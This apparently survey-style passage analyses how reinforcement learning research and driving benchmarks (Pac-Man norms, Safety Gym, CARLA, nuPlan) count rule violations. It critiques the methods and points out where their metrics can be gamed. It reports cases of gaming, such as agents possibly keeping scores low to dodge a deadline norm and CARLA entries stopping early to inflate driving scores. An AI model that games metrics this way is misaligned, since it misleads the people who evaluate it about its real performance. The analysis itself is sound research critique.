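*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) uses normative restraining bolts in a version of Pac-Man. The maze has 55 food pellets, two ghosts and two power pellets. The agent earns 10 points for each food pellet and 500 for eating them all, and loses a point at each step. A power pellet lets it eat ghosts for a while, for 200 points each. At any other time, colliding with a ghost ends the game and loses the agent 500 points. The maximum score of 1,795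 includes the points for eating ghosts four times.

The first norm forbids eating ghosts, so the agent violates it every time it eats one. The second is a deadline norm that requires the agent to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. This duty starts when the game begins, so the agent can violate it at most once per game.

The experiments used two standard training methods based on neural networks. Deep Q-networks (DQN) estimate the value of each action, while proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. The agents' input consisted of 83 features of the game plus the state of each norm's automaton, which showed whether a duty was still pending.

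To choose the punishments, Neufeld and colleagues tried 100 settings between 50 and 5,000 for each set of norms and scored the trained agents on compliance and points. For the prohibition, the best setting was 1,637, about eight times what a ghost is worth. Unlike in the calculation for the merchant, they weren't looking for the smallest punishment that would work.

They then trained 20 new agents with the chosen punishments and tested each for 10,000 games. The agents without punishment had trained for 20 million steps.

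| Norm | Method | Training steps with punishment | Violations per game without punishment | Violations per game with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't eat ghosts | DQN | 2.5 million | 3.71 | 0.009 |
| Don't eat ghosts | PPO | 5 million | 3.64 | 0.005 |
| Eat a ghost before 100 points | DQN | 20 million | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Eat a ghost before 100 points | PPO | 10 million | 0.73 | 0.056 |

For the deadline norm, the average is also the share of games with a violation, so the punished DQN agents missed the deadline in 12 percent of games. For the prohibition, an average of 0.009 could mean one ghost in 0.9 percent of games or four ghosts in about 0.2 percent. The two averages are therefore not directly comparable, but the punishment clearly reduced violations of the prohibition more, by over 99 percent, compared with 81 percent (DQN) and 92 percent (PPO) for the deadline norm.

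One likely reason is that the punishment for missing the deadline comes some time after the choices that caused it. Neufeld and colleagues give this explanation in another part of the study, where DQN agents that learned from images of the game failed to perform well when both norms applied. The agents had learned each norm separately, with 0.0009 violations per game for the prohibition and 0.14 for the deadline norm.

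The prohibition reduced the DQN agents' average score from 1,490 to 869 because they had to give up the points for ghosts, although they won more often. The deadline norm reduced the score only to 1,438. Without punishment, the agents already ate almost four ghosts per game, but usually too late to meet the deadline, so they only had to eat the first one sooner.

### When the two norms conflict

An agent that has both norms must break one of them once its score reaches 100. Neufeld and colleagues gave the deadline norm priority, so the best the agent can do is eat one ghost early and leave the others alone. The PPO agents, which had the feature-based input, came close to this behavior. They missed the deadline in 3.6 percent of games, ate an average of 1.03 ghosts per game, and ate more than one in only 5.6 percent of games. The reset should produce this result, because the agent is still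 penalized for eating a second ghost after the first.

The DQN agents missed the deadline in 40.6 percent of games and ate an average of only 0.093 ghosts per game, so they ate a ghost in at most 9.3 percent of games. In about half of all games, they therefore neither ate a ghost nor missed the deadline. This outcome, which the study does not discuss, is possible only if their score never reached 100.

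The deadline is a number of points rather than a time, so an agent can avoid violating the norm by keeping its score low or losing early, like the delivery robot that ends its shift at 11:59. The averages don't show whether the DQN agents learned to do this or some just played badly. Either way, the count of missed deadlines makes them look more compliant than they were, because it leaves out games that ended before the deadline.

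Neufeld and colleagues also tested a third norm, which required the agent to stop for one turn after eating a ghost. With all three norms and a new set of punishments, the DQN agents missed the deadline in 12 percent of games and ate 0.86 ghosts per game. The DQN agents never broke the third norm, while the PPO agents broke it about three times in a thousand games.

### Correcting an agent that is already trained

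Restraining bolts change what an agent learns, so adding a norm usually requires retraining. *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning* (Adam and Eiter, 2025) proposes policy fixing for agents already in use when someone adds a norm. A planner looks a few steps ahead and replaces the agent's next actions with ones that break the norm less.

The planner adds up the penalties for all the later steps in each possible future and chooses the plan whose worst total is lowest. If several plans tie, it takes the one closest to what the agent had learned to do. A hard budget also limits this worst total, but by capping it rather than minimizing it. In the experiments, Adam and Eiter used a variant that weighs penalties against the agent's preferences.

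In a gardening game on a large grid, an agent had to reach a target without killing plants. The original agent killed 11.2 plants per run on average. Planning one step ahead reduced this to 6.0, and planning six steps ahead with a wider view reduced it to 2.7. Looking further ahead takes much longer when the environment is unpredictable. With moving frogs on the grid, planning took about 0.3 seconds per step at the shortest setting and 6.5 seconds at the longest.

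The third experiment involves lasting violations. A network router stores copies of recent data, and one norm forbids it from keeping news items for more than 10 time steps. The penalty depends on the item's age. In one scenario with 419 data packages, violations of this norm fell from 2,352 to 128. The first figure is far larger than the number of packages, so the count apparently includes the same item at several time steps.

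Policy fixing treats every norm as a maintenance obligation, so it cannot express an achievement obligation. A planner that looks six steps ahead would also not notice a distant deadline until it was near, when it might be too late to meet.

Neufeld and colleagues compared three methods for enforcing the ban on eating ghosts. Agents broke the ban 0.19 times per game with policy fixing, 0.06 times with a later method that builds the fixes into training, and less than 0.01 times with restraining bolts. The comparison somewhat favours restraining bolts, because those agents trained with the norm from the start and used more training data. Policy fixing is meant to keep an agent in service until it can be retrained.

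### The missing test of the reset rule

None of the experiments in the three papers on normative restraining bolts trains an agent on a maintenance obligation. They use deadlines and norms that the agent can break in a single step, such as the bans on entering dangerous areas and eating ghosts. For a simple ban, the automaton needs only an initial state and a final one, so the previous state is always the initial state and both kinds of reset give the same punishments. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about the rule that punishes a long stay in the fire lane more than a short one.

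A useful test would change only the reset rule, keeping the map, the training method and the size of the punishment the same. It would need at least three norms: a maintenance obligation that starts with a signal, a deadline duty that lapses when the agent misses it, and a deadline duty that remains in force after the agent misses it. Researchers would train agents on each norm with no reset, a return to the initial state, and a return to the previous state. For each agent, they would report the number of violating steps, the number of separate stretches of violation, the share of episodes with any violation, and how late the agent was in meeting its deadlines.

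## Experiments on constrained reinforcement learning

In most experiments with constrained agents, the simulator assigns a cost to unsafe situations, and the agent has to keep that cost within a limit. The merchant and Pac-Man studies use explicit norms instead. To find out how the type of limit affects what an agent learns, a researcher would train the same agent under each type and change nothing else. Published comparisons usually also change the learning algorithm, the agent's input or the reward, so any gain could come from those changes instead.

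### The average cost in Safety Gym

A common starting point is OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes its 18 benchmark tasks. A robot earns reward for doing its job and separately incurs costs for unsafe behaviour. Its average total cost per episode must stay below a threshold the researcher chooses, so the limit is a budget on expected cost. The objects move to random places before every episode, so the robot can't succeed by memorising one safe route.

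Ray and colleagues prefer a limit to a penalty because the right penalty is hard to find in advance. They also discuss the objection that limits only move the problem, since someone still has to write the cost function and may write it badly. They reply that designers can learn cost functions from human judgments, and that a rule against hitting people remains useful when the robot gets a new job. This reply does not settle how to count violations, because a cost function for that rule could add a cost once per blow or at every step of contact.

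Ray and colleagues recommend evaluating an agent by the final policy's reward, the final policy's cost, and the average cost per step over all of training. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), many benchmark studies compare only the first two.

None of the three numbers shows how long violations last. An average cost of 20 per episode could come from 20 brief violations in every episode, one long violation in every episode, or a few episodes with very high costs, like those Tetteh and Fleming found. Researchers could tell these apart by also recording the number of unbroken stretches of violation and the share of episodes with any violation.

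Ray and colleagues also found that the algorithm matters even when the tasks, the costs and the type of limit stay the same. They tested two standard methods, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and PPO, with a penalty that adapts during training, as in the Lagrangian approach. They compared these with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which calculates the penalty from scratch at each update. To their surprise, CPO did poorly by comparison. A similar gap between two papers' methods would therefore be weak evidence for a new type of limit.

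*GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark that builds on Safety Gym, argues for testing all algorithms on one platform in controlled environments. A shared platform removes differences between tasks, but it doesn't separate the effect of a limit from the effect of the algorithm that enforces it.

### Showing the agent its remaining budget

Agents trained on an expected budget usually can't observe how much of it is left. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) instead imposes a hard budget and adds the remaining budget to the state.

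Their agent minimises a task cost instead of maximising a reward. Each step has its ordinary task cost until the agent overspends the budget, and a cost of n after that. In theory n is infinite, but a learner needs a finite number. Sootla and colleagues prove that the best achievable value approaches that of the infinite version as n grows.

This cost never stops, because an overspent budget can't recover when safety costs are never negative. The punishment from a restraining bolt without a reset has the same problem. A delivery robot that has overspent its minutes in the fire lane would have no reason to drive out. If n is finite, the robot would also have a reason to delay overspending until few steps remain.

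Sootla and colleagues designed their method as a change to the environment, so it works with any learning algorithm. They tested it mostly with PPO, TRPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), and report that it can outperform leading methods when meeting the constraint matters most. Comparing methods with the same learning algorithm removes one source of confounding, but PPO with an adaptive penalty and PPO with their method still differ in the type of limit, the agent's input and the penalty.

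One more training run would help to separate the effect of seeing the remaining budget from the effect of the hard limit. The researcher could show the remaining budget to the agent with the adaptive penalty while still limiting only its average cost. If that agent did as well as the one with the hard budget, the gain would come from the extra information.

The same number is also a stricter limit as a hard budget than as an expected one. The agent with the hard budget can therefore have lower cost and lower reward even if both agents learn perfectly, so a fair comparison needs several budgets for each agent. The method makes this easy because the budget is the starting value of one part of the state. Sootla and colleagues can train a single policy on randomly chosen budgets and use it for all of them.

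### Limiting the largest cost

*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (SCPO) limits the largest cost of any step in an episode, averaged over episodes. A method built to limit sums can also limit a maximum if it counts, at each step, only the amount by which the cost exceeds the largest cost so far. If the delivery robot sticks out into the lane by 10, 30, 30 and 20 centimetres at successive steps, the counted amounts are 10, 20, 0 and 0, which add up to the maximum of 30.

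The robot can then stay at 30 centimetres for another hour without further penalty, so it has no reason to leave, just as with a one-off penalty.

The paper that introduced SCPO reports that it performed significantly better than existing methods on simulated robot locomotion. Its successor, *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (ASCPO), compares 12 methods on tasks where a simple simulated robot faces one, four or eight pillars. The table gives the main cost score for eight of these methods; lower scores are safer.

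| Method | What it limits | One pillar | Four pillars |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | Nothing | 0.118 | 0.413 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Average total cost | 0.069 | 0.338 |
| CPO | Average total cost | 0.066 | 0.296 |
| PCPO, a variant of CPO | Average total cost | 0.081 | 0.387 |
| TRPO-CVaR | Average of the worst episodes | 0.072 | 0.361 |
| CPO-CVaR | Average of the worst episodes | 0.199 | 0.311 |
| SCPO | Largest cost, on average | 0.052 | 0.251 |
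| ASCPO | Largest cost, with high probability | 0.027 | 0.234 |

SCPO and ASCPO, which limit the largest cost, had the best results, and ASCPO also had the highest reward of all 12 methods on both tasks. This suggests that limiting the largest cost works best and doesn't make the task harder, but both methods also use new algorithms, and the other results suggest that the algorithm matters a great deal. With eight pillars, the three methods that limit the average total cost scored 0.60 (TRPO-Lagrangian), 0.84 (CPO) and 4.62 (PCPO), an almost eightfold difference under one type of limit. PCPO even did worse than TRPO with no limit, which scored 2.36.

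In the table, the two pairs with and without CVaR (conditional value-at-risk) come closest to differing only in the limit. Limiting the average of the worst episodes instead of the average of all episodes raised the cost score in all four comparisons, slightly in three and threefold for CPO with one pillar. The CVaR limits may still have worked, because they are meant to improve the worst episodes, and those can improve while the averaged score gets worse.

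With four pillars, two methods not in the table had lower costs than ASCPO. TRPO-SL, which adds a safety layer that corrects single actions, had a cost of 0.221, and TRPO-FAC, based on *Feasible Actor-Critic*, had a cost of 0.198. The results don't include the spread across training runs, so small gaps, such as the one between SCPO and ASCPO with four pillars, could be due to chance.

### Ending the episode at a violation

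A simple way to enforce a limit is to stop the episode when the agent breaks it. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) builds a training method on this idea and argues that the terminated task has the same best policy and value as the original constrained task.

This is plausible for a hard budget, as long as the agent loses more than it gains by breaking the limit, but it can't be true in general for an expected budget. An expected budget of one minute per shift allows a robot to park in the fire lane for 20 minutes on one shift in 20, while a rule that ends the shift after the first minute of parking prevents the other 19.

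Immediate termination also prevents the agent from seeing what happens after a violation during training, so it learns nothing about how to recover from one. A delivery robot trained this way gets no practice at driving out of the fire lane. If a trolley pushes it into the lane on a real shift, it has to rely on a policy that was never trained there. The designer could give it that practice by starting some training episodes inside the lane and letting them continue. The same starting position could be used as a test, scored by the number of minutes the robot takes to leave.

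*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* acknowledges that termination limits the states an agent visits. To compensate, it adds context models to the learner, and it reports higher reward and lower cost on several benchmarks. Early termination and context models were introduced together, so either could explain the improvement. Training an agent with context models on the original task would help separate their effects.

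*CaT* ("Constraints as Terminations", 2024) makes termination random and limits the probability of a violation. It requires few changes to standard PPO code and no extra computation. The four-legged robot Solo-12 learned to cross difficult terrain with it. Because little else changes, a comparison between ordinary PPO and this version should have less confounding than most.

Random termination affects a lasting violation differently from termination that always follows the first violating step. If each violating step ends the episode with probability 0.1, an agent that stays in violation has ten steps on average before the episode ends, so it can gain some experience of leaving. It also has a reason to leave, because if the rest of the episode is worth 50, each further violating step loses it 5 on average. The chance that the episode is still going after ten such steps is 0.9^10, or about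 35 percent.

This incentive fades towards the end of the episode, when the agent has less reward left to lose. If the remaining steps have a negative value, the agent benefits from violating the norm to end the episode. This may be why the robot arm ended up colliding in every episode.

Wachi and colleagues use an emergency stop that ends the episode before a violation instead of after it. On grid worlds and Safety Gym tasks, they report better performance than leading methods, with no violations even in training. Avoiding violations in training matters when it takes place in the real world, where a violation does harm. But an agent that never violates the norm in training doesn't learn to recover from a violation. Other methods may also lack an emergency stop, so such a comparison tests the stop along with the constraint.

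### A humanoid and a drone

The 2026 trials by Mestres and colleagues are closer to practice because the team ran policies trained in simulation on real robots without further training. A Unitree G1 humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl, and a small Crazyflie drone learned to fly between targets among moving obstacles.

Each task had its own safe region. When walking, the humanoid had to keep the base of its body at least 67 centimetres high, limit its tilt and keep its balance point within its feet. When squatting, it had to stay above 40 centimetres. When crawling, it had to keep its base and head below 20 centimetres. The drone had to stay at least 10 centimetres from obstacles and from the edge of the arena. The aim was to limit the share of episodes in which the robot left the safe region to 10 percent for the humanoid and 5 percent for the drone.

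Their method checks each policy update that PPO proposes, using simulated runs to estimate how the update would affect the total safety cost. If the estimate meets the constraint, the method accepts the update. Otherwise, it substitutes the nearest update that meets the constraint. If no such update exists, the method only tries to reduce the cost.

Mestres and colleagues trained with five random seeds and plotted the average and standard deviation of the reward and of the share of episodes with a violation. Their method had clearly fewer violations than ordinary PPO on all tasks. On the walking and drone tasks, its reward was comparable to PPO's.

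Ordinary PPO is a weak baseline on the humanoid tasks because its reward there contained no safety penalty. The squatting task, which has the most informative comparison, shows that the new method was safer than CPO and earned more reward. It was also safer than PPO with an adaptive penalty and earned about the same. But PPO with a well-chosen fixed penalty did about as well on both measures, so the constraint's main advantage on that task was avoiding the search for the right penalty. Mestres and colleagues stress that the right penalty weight varies from task to task and that they see no way to choose it in advance.

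The new method also has settings, and the one controlling how strongly the constraint's current value affects an update is 5,000 times as large for the drone as for the humanoid. Mestres and colleagues report that the drone settings needed little tuning, but that PPO's training became unstable when they increased its safety penalties.

The squatting comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filter, because the adaptive-penalty baseline limited the mean cost per step while the new method limited a discounted sum of costs.

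The formal guarantee is vacuous at the settings Mestres and colleagues used. Discounting raises their worst-case bound for the humanoid to about 30 times the 10 percent limit, far above 100 percent. For the drone, with 1,000 steps per episode, the factor is about 2,300. They note that the guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed. The evidence for safety therefore comes from the measured violation rate.

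Training counted every unsafe step against the robots, but the plots show only the rate of episodes with at least one unsafe step. That rate doesn't show how long violations lasted.

The training procedure also cuts experience into short segments, 24 decisions long for squatting, crawling and the drone. The estimate of a decision's safety cost stops at the end of its segment, so when a decision starts a five-second violation on the humanoid, its estimate includes less than half a second of that violation. Later decisions during the violation have their own safety costs, so training still encourages the robot to end it. The drone can practise ending violations because its episodes continue when it comes too close to something and end only if it touches it.

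### Learning to meet a deadline

Liu, Lu and colleagues argue in *Deadline-Safe Reach-Avoid Control Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning* that many reward functions encourage an agent to arrive as early as possible when the task only requires it to meet a deadline. The difference matters when the fastest plan isn't the most reliable. Suppose one route gets the delivery robot to the ward at 11:40 on nine days in ten but after the noon deadline on the tenth, and another gets it there at 11:58 every day. A reward for speed may favor the first route, while a reward only for meeting the deadline favors the second.

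Rewarding the agent only at the deadline would give the right incentive, but the agent might never find the goal by trial and error. Designers therefore often add a small reward for getting closer. Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that is three moves from its goal and has a deadline of five steps. It receives 1 for each move closer and 10 for being at the goal at step 5. They claim that this reward favours the fastest policy, but the effect is small without discounting. Arriving at step 3 or 4 gives a total of 13, and arriving at step 5 gives 12, because the 10 replaces the last 1. Discounting strengthens the preference for speed, and so does penalising the remaining distance at every step.

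Their solution is to take back the early rewards. The agent earns 1 for each move closer and 10 when it first reaches the goal. It then loses what it earned on the way, spread over the steps that remain. If it arrives at step 3, the total is

1 + 1 + 10 − 1 − 1 = 10.

If it waits for two steps and arrives at step 5, the early rewards come off the final one, and the total is

0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + (10 − 2) = 10.

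Every policy that arrives on time gets the same total. In a second version of the reward, every episode that misses the deadline has a total of −10. If P is the probability of arriving on time, the expected total is

10·P − 10·(1 − P) = 20·P − 10,

so the agent gets the most reward by making P as large as possible.

This is a one-off penalty for a missed deadline. The episode ends at the deadline, so the agent learns nothing about delivering late. In Liu and colleagues' proof, an episode with a collision also totals −10. An agent that can no longer arrive on time therefore loses nothing more by hitting an obstacle.

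They tested the reward in simulation on an electric motor that has to turn to a target position and on a rotating body, such as a satellite, that has to reach a target orientation. All agents learned with SAC. One baseline used a reward based on signal temporal logic, a language for timed requirements, and the other used the distance to the target and to the obstacle. The table gives the percentage of tests in which the agent reached the target on time without a collision, first for the new reward and then for the logic-based one.

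| Task | 15 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor, with an obstacle | 86.5 and 76.1 | 96.7 and 94.8 | 100.0 and 99.9 |
| Orientation, no obstacle | 63.6 and 51.5 | 81.6 and 76.1 | 96.9 and 95.2 |
| Orientation, with an obstacle | 62.7 and 54.0 | 81.0 and 70.4 | 97.2 and 93.8 |

The distance-based reward never exceeded 16 percent. The new reward's advantage over the logic-based one was largest at the shortest deadline in two of the three tasks, and small in all three at 30 steps. Liu and colleagues explain that an agent that always hurries will meet a long deadline anyway.

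For the orientation tasks, each agent was tested from 1,000 starting points. Chance differences between starting points have a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a gap of 12 points is much larger than they would produce. But the tables don't show how much the results vary when the same method trains a new agent, so the smaller gaps are uncertain.

A separate test used a learning method with a formal guarantee. After about seven training episodes, the motor met a 100-step deadline from 98 percent of 50 starting points. This was its best result, and its performance then fluctuated.

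The main comparison is also confounded. The new reward depends on the time left and on the rewards so far, so Liu and colleagues add both to the agent's state, along with a flag for having reached the goal. The baselines apparently used the original state. Liu and colleagues themselves attribute the unsteady results of the distance-based reward on the motor task to its "unawareness of the deadline", and Pardo and colleagues had already shown that a clock alone can change what an agent learns. The paper lacks a test that gives the baselines the same enlarged state but keeps their original rewards. If their results then matched those of the new reward, the added state information would explain the improvement.

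The timed reward machines of Roy and colleagues could make such tests easier. Their agents learned when to wait to earn more reward, whether clocks counted whole units or a delay could have any length. The machine contains the timing rules and the clocks, separately from the learning algorithm. A researcher could therefore replace a single penalty at the deadline with one that grows during the delay, without changing the learner or the clocks.

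## How driving benchmarks count broken traffic rules

A driving benchmark is a set of test drives, usually in simulation, with a formula for scoring each drive. Its designers must decide how to count violations of each traffic rule they include. The CARLA leaderboard has software drive a simulated car along fixed routes. nuPlan starts short simulated drives from recordings of real traffic. The two benchmarks count some of the same violations very differently.

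### CARLA: a penalty for each infraction

CARLA scores a route by multiplying the percentage that the car completes by an infraction penalty, which is 1 for a clean drive and falls towards 0 as infractions add up. In version 2.0, which CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* describes, each type of infraction j has a factor p_j, and n_j infractions of that type multiply the score by p_j that many times:

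P = Π p_j^(n_j).

Since March 2025, the current version has been 2.1. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, each type has a coefficient c_j instead, and the penalty is

P = 1/(1 + Σ c_j·n_j).

| Infraction | Factor in 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 | Penalty for one infraction in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
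| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

A first infraction lowers the score by almost the same amount in both versions. The versions differ when infractions accumulate.

CARLA has a separate rule for each violation that lasts too long to count as a single event. It checks for driving too slowly each time the car completes a quarter of the route, with a coefficient of up to 0.4, so a car that drives too slowly for the whole route gets at most four penalties. If traffic blocks the car for four minutes in one of the test scenarios, CARLA releases it and applies a coefficient of 0.4 once for the missed deadline.

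CARLA penalises off-road driving by deducting the share of the route that the car drove off the road. A car that completes the route but drives a tenth of it on the verge scores about 90 if it does nothing else wrong. The penalty for each metre off the road exactly cancels the reward for that metre. A car stuck behind an obstacle can therefore gain by driving round it on the grass, because the road beyond counts in full.

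### nuPlan: a different measure for each rule

A nuPlan drive lasts up to 15 seconds, and the simulator updates ten times a second. Its score is a weighted average of several measures, multiplied by further measures that can halve it or reduce it to zero. The table follows the nuPlan documentation (2023).

| Rule | What nuPlan measures | Largest effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cause no collisions | Number of collisions, each counted once however long it lasts | Zero (half for one object, such as a cone) |
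| Stay on the drivable area | Whether a corner of the car is ever more than 0.3 m outside | Zero |
| Don't drive against traffic | Metres driven against the flow within any one second | Half above 2 m, zero above 6 m |
| Keep a safe gap | Whether a collision is ever less than 0.95 seconds away | Loses 5/16 |
| Keep to the speed limit | Excess speed added up over time | Loses 4/16 |

The rest of the average is progress (weight 5) and comfort (weight 2). The documentation is inconsistent about driving against traffic. In its text, a drive with more than 6 metres against the flow scores zero, but its table lists the rule as part of the average, with a weight of 5. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) treats the rule as a multiplier, as the text does, and the table above follows that paper.

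Because the window for wrong-way driving is only one second long, the rule in effect limits speed, not total distance. A car that drives against traffic at 1.9 metres per second for ten seconds covers 19 metres and is not penalised under this rule, while a car that does so at 7 metres per second for a single second scores zero.

Speeding is the only violation in the table for which both size and duration matter. The score for this rule is

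max(0, 1 − (total excess)/(2.23 × length of the drive)),

where the total excess is the area under the graph of excess speed against time, and 2.23 metres per second is about 5 miles per hour. This area is the extra distance that the car covers by speeding. Going 1 metre per second over the limit for ten seconds therefore counts the same as going 10 over for one second, although a crash at the higher speed would be much worse. Once the average excess over the drive reaches 2.23, further speeding has no effect on this part of the score.

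The two benchmarks differ most in how they penalize leaving the road. In CARLA, the penalty grows from very small for a brief excursion to large for a long one. In nuPlan, a tenth of a second with one corner of the car too far off the road reduces the score to zero, so staying off longer doesn't lower it further.

### One red light, three red lights and a long spell of speeding

Each row shows the scores, out of 100, for a car that commits the violation in the first column and otherwise drives perfectly. In the last row, the car goes 1 metre per second over the limit for a whole 15-second nuPlan drive or a whole CARLA route.

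| Violation | CARLA 2.0 | CARLA 2.1 | nuPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One red light | 70 | 71.4 | 100 |
| Three red lights | 34.3 | 45.5 | 100 |
| Speeding throughout | 100 | 100 | 88.8 |

Neither benchmark penalizes both speeding and running red lights. CARLA lists no infraction for speeding, and nuPlan lists no measure for red lights, so a car that runs a red light in nuPlan loses points only if this leads to something nuPlan does measure, such as a collision. The nuPlan figure for speeding comes from a total excess of 15 metres out of a possible 33.45. This lowers the speeding measure, which carries a quarter of the total weight, by about 45 percent.

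The coefficients also imply how many violations of one kind equal one violation of another. In CARLA 2.1, running four stop signs lowers the score exactly as much as hitting one pedestrian. Probably no one considers these equally bad. CARLA ranks its infractions by severity, and Karnchanachari and colleagues weight their measures by importance and base their thresholds on legal requirements and normal human driving. These are designers' judgments, and a score calculated from them can't show whether they match the harm. They also need not match how the law counts violations, since a driver who speeds for ten minutes might get one ticket.

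Another count can make the same drives look different. Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, reports the average driving score and the share of routes with a perfect score. Running one stop sign fails a route under the second measure, just as hitting three pedestrians does. The driving system TransFuser++ averaged 84 but had a perfect score on only 67 percent of routes.

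### When stopping early beats finishing

Those Bench2Drive results come from *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024), which also identifies a flaw in CARLA's version 2.0 score. On a long route, a car could score higher by stopping partway than by driving to the end.

Let L be the length of the route in kilometres, x the share that the car completes, and I the factor by which its infractions typically multiply the score per kilometre. The expected score is then roughly

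100 · x · I^(xL).

Completion grows in proportion to distance, while the penalty multiplier shrinks exponentially. The score is highest at x = −1/(L·ln I), which is −1/ln I kilometres into the route, whatever its length. Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated I = 0.43 for their system on routes averaging 10.3 kilometres, so it would score highest by stopping after 1.18 kilometres, or 11.5 percent of the route. Finishing a route of that length gives the highest score only if I is at least 0.907, which allows the car to run about one red light every 3.7 kilometres. On Bench2Drive's routes of about 150 metres, even a car with I = 0.43 would score highest by driving to the end.

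They then programmed TransFuser++ to stop after 1.5 kilometres and tested it on 20 long routes in a simulated town. The table gives averages over three evaluations.

| Training data | Stops early | Route completed | Infraction penalty | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the test town | No | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Includes the test town | Yes | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| Excludes the test town | No | 50.2% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
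| Excludes the test town | Yes | 10.9% | 0.34 | 3.73 |

Stopping raised the score three- to fivefold without making the car any better at driving. The gains also exceed the variation of a little over 1 point that Zimmerlin and colleagues saw between identical entries on the official leaderboard. But TransFuser++ learned by imitating another driving program, and its developers added the stopping rule by hand, so the result shows how people respond to a scoring rule. A reinforcement learning agent trained on this score would have the same incentive, but the result doesn't show that it would discover the trick.

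Zimmerlin and colleagues point out that no good entry on the official leaderboard completed more than 18.1 percent of its routes, and they infer that all of these entries stopped early in some way. Low completion is weak evidence for this, because a car can also get stuck. In their own tests, a system called UniAD completed only 1.4 percent of its routes even though it had no stopping rule. CARLA, which organises the leaderboard, provided better evidence when it announced version 2.1. It wrote that participants had learned to look for the best moment to stop, and that this went "against the spirit of the leaderboard".

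### Two ways to repair the score

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed using the penalty per kilometre instead of the penalty for the whole drive, so that the score becomes roughly 100·x·I. If infractions occur at a steady rate, I stays constant and the score rises until the end of the route. The drawback is that running one red light lowers the score less on a long route than on a short one, as with any measure that divides violations by distance or time.

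CARLA chose the formula with the sum in the denominator instead. Suppose all the infractions of the car with I = 0.43 are red lights, which means about 2.4 per kilometre. The approximate scores on a 10.3-kilometre route are:

| Version | Stop after 1.18 km | Stop halfway | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| 2.1 | 5.4 | 8.5 | 9.3 |

Finishing the route now gives the highest score, although the second half adds less than a point. Only the sum in the new penalty's denominator is linear, although CARLA describes the penalty itself as linear.

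The change makes early stopping useless, as the organisers expected, if infractions occur at a steady rate, but not if they are concentrated at the end of the route. Suppose a car has completed 80 percent of a route without an infraction and is expected to run one red light in the rest. It scores 80 if it stops and 100/1.4 ≈ 71 if it finishes. A developer who can predict where the car will fail can therefore still gain by stopping it before that point. Under the proposal by Zimmerlin and colleagues, the car would score about 96 for finishing a ten-kilometre route with one red light, so finishing would score higher than stopping. Their score would still reward stopping if the infractions expected in the last stretch were numerous or serious enough.

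nuPlan discourages stopping more directly, by giving a score of zero to a car that makes less than 20 percent of the progress of the human driver in the recording. A car that stops just past that point loses four-fifths of the progress measure and scores about 75 if everything else is perfect. nuPlan doesn't blame a stopped car for a collision, so stopping is still worthwhile if the car would otherwise have more than a one-in-four chance of causing a crash that reduces its score to zero.

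### Planning to break the rules as little as possible

Roboticists had already formalised the choice of how to count violations of each rule in minimum-violation planning. A minimum-violation planner searches for the least bad way to reach a goal when it can't follow every rule. The standard example is a car that has to leave its lane to pass a parked vehicle.

*Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) expresses each rule as a linear temporal logic formula with a reward that the plan earns only if the whole run satisfies the formula. The planner maximizes the total reward. Losing a rule's reward works like a one-off penalty, so once a violation is unavoidable, the rule no longer influences the plan.

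In *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013) measure violations by duration. They find the least total time that would have to be deleted from a drive for the remainder to satisfy the rule, then multiply that time by the rule's priority. Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum robot calculates the penalty for suspending a norm in much the same way, except that it discounts later steps.

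Suppose one plan leaves the lane once for six seconds, and another leaves it three times for one second each. Tůmová and colleagues' measure rates the plans equally. Reyes Castro and colleagues' measure rates the three short departures better because they total three seconds rather than six, while a penalty for each departure would favour the single long one. A newer driving score, described in *epdms metrics* from the open-source project Autoware, allows a car to be more than half a metre from the centre of its route for up to two seconds at a time. Under that limit, the three short departures do not count as violations, and a car can restart the clock by returning briefly to its lane.

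Reyes Castro and colleagues also avoid CARLA's trade-offs between rules of very different importance. They sort the rules into ranked classes, add up the violations within each class, and compare plans on the highest class first, much as Neufeld and colleagues do with ranked norms. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses a similar hierarchy, with a weight for each rule. If hitting pedestrians is in a higher class than running stop signs, hitting one pedestrian counts as worse than running any number of stop signs. But the ranking applies however small the violation is, so if staying off the pavement ranks above staying in the right lane, the planner will accept an hour in the wrong lane to avoid a tenth of a second on the pavement.
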